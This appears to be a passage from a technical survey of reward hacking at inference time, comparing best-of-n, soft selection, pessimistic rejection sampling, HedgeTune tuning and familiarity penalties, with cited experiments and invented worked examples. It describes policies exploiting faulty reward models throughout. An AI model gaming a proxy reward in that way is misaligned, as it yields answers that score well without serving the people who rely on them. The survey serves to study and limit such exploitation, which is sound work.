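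Selection uses only the order of the scores, so it does not have this problem. Suppose a good answer scores one point more than a mediocre one, and the developer compresses all score differences by a factor of 100. Best-of-n still makes the same choice. KL-regularised training with β = 1 would increase the good answer's probability relative to the mediocre one's by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 before the compression, but by only 1% after it. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n.

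They tested the training side with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used a high-quality reward model in place of the true reward. The scorers they compared included the following.

| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on a public dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
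| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed true reward improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. During the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model worked better than even the uncompressed true reward. That advantage can be temporary, because longer training on a learned model makes the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall.

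The reward model with compressed scores is therefore poor for training but perfect for selection. The model that learned from the policy's own answers trains the policy quickly because its scores are widely spread, but it ranks about one pair in three wrongly. A developer who has both should train with the second model and select with the first, instead of looking for a single best reward model.

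Of the learned scorers in the table, the model trained on the public dataset was the most accurate on that dataset but the least accurate on the policy's answers. This is another reason to test possible selectors on the trained policy's own samples.

Calibration makes the distinction less important. Before training begins, reward quantiles have a variance of 1/12 for every reward model without ties, so training with a reward model whose scores are close together would be no slower than training with any other. For a developer using InfAlign, the main reason to use separate rewards is to avoid shared errors.

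### What a second reward costs

Estimates of how much computation an ensemble needs vary because its members can share more or less of their training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls ensembles impractical, since a high-quality reward model needs about as much computation to train as a base language model, and organisations typically train only one per domain. It proposes pessimistic selection with a single reward model instead. Coste and colleagues describe their ensembles as needing relatively little computation, because they fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained model. However, those copies share their pretraining, and separate pretraining made Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles more robust.

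*UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs that use less compute than an ensemble of separate reward models. Several small output layers can share one network, or each member can add its own small set of trainable parameters to a shared network (LoRA). In one comparison it cites, LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. Developers can also average the parameters of several reward models into one, so that only one model has to run at deployment. All of these designs save compute by sharing or merging parameters, so they probably keep many of the errors that the members have in common.

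A developer who needs only one independent selector may be able to use a public reward model instead of training one, after testing it on samples from the trained policy. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models in one of their experiments and found that the best one for training depended on the policy being trained.

Selection can also require far more scoring than training. Suppose training requires 640,000 scores. A service that answers 100,000 requests a day with best-of-16 needs 1.6 million scores every day, or 8 million with an ensemble of five. A scorer that uses a lot of compute may therefore be practical for training but not for selection.

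Using the training reward to pick a shortlist for an expensive second model reduces the number of samples the second model has to score, but it can undo much of the benefit of using a separate model. If 5% of samples are exploits and the training reward ranks them highest, a second model that scores exploits no differently from other samples will select one about 20% of the time from a shortlist of the top four out of 16. Drawing only four samples and scoring them all with the second model would give a rate of 5% for the same number of expensive scores. The shortlist is much safer if the second model ranks exploits last, because it then selects one only when at least four of the 16 samples are exploits, which happens about 0.7% of the time.

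### How a selection reward loses its independence

A selection reward can influence training even if the developer never uses it as the training reward. The developer might use its scores to choose a penalty weight, decide when to stop training or filter data for the next version of the policy. These uses make the selection reward less independent of training, by an amount that depends on how many options the developer compares.

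Choosing among a few finished policies does limited damage. Suppose 20 saved versions of a policy are equally good, and the selection reward's average score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error. The highest score will, on average, overestimate that version's quality by about 1.9 standard deviations of the error. This overestimate is small if the developer averages over many prompts and the errors are independent between prompts.

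Training the policy to imitate its selected answers is much riskier. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is an exploit that the selection reward ranks above everything else. Best-of-16 then returns an exploit 1.6% of the time. If the next policy exactly reproduces the distribution of selected answers, 1.6% of its single samples will be exploits, and best-of-16 with the same selection reward will return one about 23% of the time. The selection reward has become a training reward, so the sample counts multiply as they did before.

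Afrin and Shihab's bound still holds when the search for answers adapts to earlier scores, but only if the ensemble's errors remain light-tailed and average zero given everything that came before. A policy that has learned from the selector's scores tends to produce answers the selector overrates, so the selector's errors no longer average zero. The developer would then have to recalibrate the selector on the new policy's samples.

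Wan and colleagues describe the same problem in robotics, where researchers estimate a scorer's margin of error by testing it on behaviour with known outcomes. The margin is valid only while later behaviour comes from the same distribution. Training against the scorer changes that distribution, so the margin can become invalid after the next round of training.

Even if a selector has never influenced training, its scores are a biased measure of the answers it selects. In the normal example, selection alone causes reward model B to overstate the quality of those answers by 1.25. Evaluation therefore requires people or a third scorer that was not used in training or selection.

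Wan and colleagues propose reporting how much of a policy's gain transfers to such outside scorers. The developer divides the policy's gain on a panel of scorers not used to train it by its gain on the training reward. A ratio of 1 means that the two gains are equal, and a negative ratio means that the policy's score on the panel fell. The size of a positive ratio is harder to interpret. In the normal example, the ratio is 0.5 after training because half of the rise in the proxy reward is error, but the answers have still improved by one standard deviation.

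## Limiting how strongly selection follows the reward

A developer with only one reward model can still limit the damage from the model's errors, without correcting them, by relying less on its scores to choose which answer users receive. The simplest way is to draw fewer samples. Other methods choose at random among several high-scoring answers or lower the scores of answers that look unusual.

### When more samples stop helping

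Let g(u) be the average true reward of the reference policy's answers at reward quantile u. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* treats n as a continuous quantity and differentiates the expected true reward of the selected answer. The derivative simplifies to

Cov( g(u), log u )

where the covariance is over the answers that best-of-n selects at the current n. Raising n slightly therefore helps as long as, among those answers, the ones that rank higher on the proxy tend to be truly better. At the best n, the covariance is zero.

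As n grows, the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. According to the paper, it can change direction at most once, and the slope of g at the two ends of the ranking determines which pattern occurs. For example, if g rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the true reward should rise and then fall.

This claim is too general. The invented curve g(u) = 0.361u − 0.641u² + 0.333u³ rises at both ends, so by this claim the true reward should improve steadily with n. Instead, it rises until about n = 2, dips slightly until about n = 10, and then rises again. The proof is wrong because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The slopes at the two ends can also give the wrong prediction when the curve turns only once. For example, g(u) = u − 3u² rises at the bottom and falls at the top, but the true reward falls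 from n = 1 onwards.

The true reward changes direction at most once if g has a single peak, as it would if true quality rose with the proxy up to some point and then fell. Developers who can't assume a single peak should plot the whole curve instead of stopping at the first change of direction.

### Choosing softly among the samples

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and returns answer i with a probability proportional to exp(λ·rᵢ), where rᵢ is its proxy reward. The choice is uniformly random at λ = 0 and becomes ordinary best-of-n when λ is very large. For three answers that score 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0, λ = 1 gives probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%, while λ = 10 gives the top answer a probability above 99%.

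With λ fixed, enlarging the pool eventually stops strengthening the selection, because the distribution of returned answers approaches the exact solution of KL-regularised training with β = 1/λ. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) report in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, from theory and experiments, that this smoothing reduces overoptimisation, especially when the proxy reward is poor.

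Soft selection on raw scores offers little protection against an exploit with an extreme score. If an exploit scores 10 points above every other answer and λ = 1, it gets about 22,000 times the weight of each of the others, so soft selection will return it almost every time it appears in a pool of 16. Replacing the scores with quantiles limits the ratio between any two answers' weights to exp(λ).

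Best-of-Poisson randomises the size of the pool instead. It draws one answer plus a random number of extra answers, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. The compulsory answer has a quantile of at most u with probability u, and all the extra answers do with probability e^(−μ(1−u)), so

P(quantile of the winner ≤ u) = u · e^(−μ(1−u))

This distribution is almost the same as the exact solution of KL-regularised training if the reward is the quantile itself. At the same average quantile, their KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore approximate the policies that many penalty weights would produce without training a new one for each. But a large μ overoptimises just as a large n does, so the developer still has to find a safe setting.

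### Tuning the strength with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, an algorithm from the same paper, searches for that setting using answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. The true scores can come from a stronger judge or a reward model that needs too much computation to run on every request.

1. Convert the proxy scores to quantiles.
2. For a trial value of n, λ or μ, calculate how often the method would return answers at each quantile.
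3. Calculate whether a slightly stronger setting would raise or lower the average true score, and adjust the trial value until the change is zero.

The first test of HedgeTune used 60,000 generated summaries of a single text, and the true reward was made to fall as the proxy reward rose among the top-scoring ones. When the two rewards disagreed on only the top 5%, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. Because the downturn was built into the test, the result mainly confirms that tuning works when the proxy's errors have the expected shape.

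The second test used answers that Coste and colleagues had generated, with newly trained 44-million-parameter proxies and a fixed gold reward model. Where overoptimisation occurred, tuned soft selection reached the peak gold score and stayed there as the pool grew. When the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which gives the proxy no weight.

The method needs true scores for answers near the top of the ranking. About 63% of best-of-100 winners come from the top 1% of answers, but a random set of 1,000 labelled answers contains only about ten from that range. A developer would do better to label extra high-scoring answers and correct for oversampling them.

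### Coverage and the cost of a large pool

HedgeTune requires data on the true reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what a developer can guarantee with only an imperfect reward model and no such data. They compare the selected answer with one from a better policy π*, which the developer would like to match. Two quantities determine how close the selected answer can get.

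One is ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the sampled policy's answers. The other is coverage, which measures how well the sampled policy already produces the answers that π* would give:

C = E_π*[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

A low C means good coverage. If good answers make up 1% of the reference policy's output, and π* returns only those answers, in the same relative proportions, then C = 100.

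Up to a constant factor, Huang and colleagues bound the true reward that best-of-N loses relative to π* by

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + ε · √N

where R is the maximum reward. The bound applies once N is large enough relative to C. Its first part shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second part grows because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely. The mean squared error on selected answers can therefore be up to N·ε², which allows an average error of up to ε·√N.

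Even with the N that best balances the two parts, the bound on the loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times as large. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N improves on this rate in the worst case, whereas other methods can achieve a loss proportional to ε. Best-of-N does worse because N controls both how widely it searches and how closely its selection follows the reward model.

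Best-of-N achieves the better rate when π* makes no answer much more likely than the reference policy does. This can happen when answers are either right or wrong, because a policy that returns only correct answers, in their original proportions, raises the probability of each by the same factor.

### Pessimism by rejection sampling

InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two roles. N sets the number of samples, and a penalty weight β sets how far selection may trust the scores. The method multiplies the probability of an answer with score r by

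max( 0, (r − t) / β )

where the threshold t makes the weights average one. This is the exact solution of reward maximisation with a χ² penalty, which punishes large increases in probability more severely than a KL penalty does. The weight grows linearly with the score, not exponentially.

The difference is largest for rare exploits. In the earlier example, where a one-in-a-million exploit scores 10 points above everything else, KL-regularised training with β = 0.5 made the exploit almost certain. At the same β, the linear weight multiplies its probability by only about 21.

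To sample from this distribution, the method first draws N answers and uses their scores to calculate t. It then draws another batch and goes through it one answer at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first accepted answer, or one extra draw if it accepts none. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same samples for both steps.

Once N is large enough, the loss relative to π* is at most a constant times

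√C · ε + β · C + ε² / β

With β = ε/√C, all three parts equal √C·ε, which is within a constant factor of the smallest loss any method can guarantee. For a fixed β, drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee, although actual performance can fall if it starts above the guaranteed level. The developer has to choose β without knowing C or ε.

Huang and colleagues tested pessimism on maths and science questions with N = 8,192. With Phi-3-Mini as the policy and the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school-level maths by 5.6% relative to single samples, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N did about as well as pessimism or slightly better on those problems. They used the best β for pessimism but did not tune N for best-of-N, so the results show that pessimism is safer when the pool is too large, but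 not that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

### Why win rate gives a different verdict

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n because it measures success by how often the selected answer beats one from the sampled policy, regardless of the margin. It also measures the reward model's error by the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

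Win rate and average reward can rank the same methods differently. Suppose ordinary answers all have a true reward of 0. One method scores +1 on 95% of prompts and −100 on the rest, and another scores +1 on 80% and 0 on the rest. The first method has the higher win rate against ordinary answers (95% versus 90%, counting ties as half) but the lower average reward (−4.05 versus 0.8).

| | Success as average true reward | Success as win rate |
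|---|---|---|
| Reward model's error | Mean squared error of its scores | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen n | Can fall short of the best possible guarantee | Matches it up to a logarithmic factor |
| Method whose guarantee survives large pools | Linear weights and rejection sampling | Random choice among the top 1/M |
| Setting still to choose | β | M |

When performance is measured by win rate and selection can make answers at most M times as likely, the loss from reward errors is at most about M times the share of misordered pairs. There is a second loss, equal to the share of π*'s output that lies beyond the M-fold limit. The paper proves that, up to constant factors, no method can beat the best trade-off between these two losses in the worst case. Best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of that trade-off.

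The average reward matters more where a rare bad answer could do serious harm. Win rate suits tasks such as creative writing, where people can say which answer they prefer but not by how much.

Best-of-n still overoptimises when n is too large, so the paper also proposes a simple variant that draws N answers, keeps the top 1/M by proxy reward and returns one of these at random. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, it picks from the 100 highest-scoring answers. However large N is, no answer becomes much more than M times as likely as under the original policy. Measured by win rate, the χ² method can do worse than this variant by an arbitrarily large factor on specially constructed problems.

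The variant eliminates only the reward hacking that comes from increasing N, though the paper describes it as eliminating reward hacking. A badly chosen M can still do great harm. The 1% of answers that the earlier faulty reward model scores highest are actually the worst, so setting M = 100 would return almost only those answers.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

The methods so far treat all high-scoring answers alike, regardless of how reliable each score is likely to be. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a larger penalty from an answer's score the more unusual the answer looks. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. At deployment, the penalty is proportional to the network's prediction error, because a large error suggests that the answer is unlike those the network was trained on.

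The researchers trained this predictor on a 3-billion-parameter policy's answers to school-level maths problems from GSM8K. They then selected from up to 512 answers on those problems and on two harder benchmarks. The table gives accuracy with the largest pool.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
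| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3%, so the penalty beat best-of-n even with a well-chosen n. The paper describes GSM8K accuracy as rising steadily with n, but its table shows a fall from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1%. On the two harder benchmarks, the developer would have done better to ignore the reward model and choose the most familiar answer.

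Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer lacked the required final line, while the answer the penalty favoured was correct and followed the format. A familiar format is a useful sign of correctness on these tasks, but a penalty that relies on it would miss a wrong answer written in the usual style.

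The larger networks reproduced the reward model's representations more closely but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unusual answers well, which made those answers harder to detect.

### Mixed results with robots

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested soft selection on a robot policy that turned camera images and instructions into movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each candidate movement and scored it for safety and progress. They added controlled errors to the simulator and ran 60 simulated tasks ten times each.

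Selecting from 75 candidates still helped on average, raising the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% without selection to 47.0%, pooled over three kinds of error. With an accurate simulator, the share was 49.8%. On some tasks, however, adding candidates clearly made results worse. For example, when the verifier's simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, safe completion on one group of tasks fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

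The table shows the effect of soft selection from 75 candidates. For each error, it uses the sharpness that the study highlights.

| Simulator error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

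Each completion rate has a margin of error of more than three points, so chance could explain part of these gains. The best sharpness also depended on the verifier's error, which a developer would not know in advance.

Khattar and colleagues also refitted the relative weights of safety and progress, using accurate scores for saved situations. With 75 candidates, the new weights raised safe completion to 86% on the group of tasks where it had fallen to 70%. Over all the held-out tasks, they barely helped when the arm responded too strongly, and they reduced safe completions and increased violations when it responded too weakly. With noisy positions, they increased both safe completions and violations.

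Such adjustments could not prevent some errors. Khattar and colleagues counted decisions in which the verifier predicted no violation but the chosen movement caused one. When positions were noisy and selection was limited to movements predicted to be safe, the count rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A filter that uses the same predictions can't remove these errors.

### Choosing n for a trained policy

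None of the experiments described here sampled from a policy trained on the selection reward, so the effects of doing so have to be inferred. The theorems of Huang and colleagues apply however the sampled policy was trained. But they depend on coverage and reward error measured on that policy's own answers, and training changes both.

Training can improve coverage by making good answers more common, or worsen it by removing variety. It also tends to raise the reward error, because it favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose an exploit's score is 10 points too high and training raises its frequency from one in a million to one in a hundred. Its contribution to the mean squared error grows from 0.0001 to 1. If the exploit accounts for all the error and coverage stays the same, the theory's optimal N falls about 22-fold, ignoring logarithmic factors.

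Pessimism can fail for the same reason. At β = 0.5, linear weights returned the one-in-a-million exploit only about 21 times in a million. If the sampled policy produces the exploit once in a hundred answers, the same setting returns it about 21% of the time. The penalty discourages large departures from the sampled policy, so it gives little protection once that policy produces the exploit regularly.

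Exact training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), and soft selection from a large pool multiplies it by exp(λr), so the total strength is 1/β + λ. If λ = 3 is best for the reference policy and training used β = 0.5, that leaves λ = 1 for selection. For best-of-n, sample counts multiply, so if training reproduces best-of-m, the developer should divide the reference policy's best n by m.

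The invented example below uses the reward model with the faulty top hundredth and a trained policy that exactly reproduces best-of-4. Each method's setting is close to the best one for the reference policy. The figures are average true quantiles, and all methods except best-of-9 use a very large pool. Without selection, the reference policy averages 0.50 and the trained policy 0.77.

| Method | Reference policy | Trained policy, original quantiles | Trained policy, recalculated quantiles |
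|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-9 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Random choice from the top seventh | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft selection, λ = 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Linear weights, β = 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Best-of-9 and the random choice from the top seventh depend only on the order of the answers, so they select as strongly after training as before, and the results are worse than with no selection. Soft selection and linear weights still help if the developer keeps the quantiles calculated on the reference policy. Half of the trained policy's answers score above the reference policy's 84th percentile, so their quantiles are close together and selection is gentler. Recalculating the quantiles on the trained policy spreads them from 0 to 1 again and removes this protection. Raw scores may not provide it either, because training left their spread unchanged in the earlier example with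 normally distributed scores.

Tuning on the trained policy recovers most of the loss in this example. Best-of-2 gives 0.82, and a random choice from the top half gives 0.86.

For the penalty on unfamiliar answers, the developer similarly has to choose which policy's answers to train the predictor on. If the developer retrains it on the trained policy's answers, exploits that training has made common will look familiar and escape the penalty. A predictor trained on the reference policy's answers avoids this, but it may also penalise real improvements from training.

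A developer can find the best n directly by drawing K answers per prompt from the trained policy and obtaining an independent true score for each. Rank them from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, and let Tᵢ be the true score of the answer in position i. The average result of best-of-n over all possible groups of n is then

Σ Tᵢ · C(i−1, n−1) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If four answers have true scores of 0, 2, 3 and 1 in that order, the averages for n = 1 to 4 are 1.5, 1.83, 1.5 and 1, so n = 2 is best. One set of labelled answers thus gives the whole curve up to K, including n = 1, which means no selection.

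The developer should average this curve over many prompts, choose the smallest n whose result is close to the peak, and check the choice on new prompts. Further training requires a new curve. A single n can still be too large for some prompts, such as those where the reward model favours agreeing with a user's false belief.

If a policy was trained specifically for best-of-16, lowering n to limit overoptimisation also removes some of the benefit of that training. Huang and colleagues list how to design training and selection together as an open problem.
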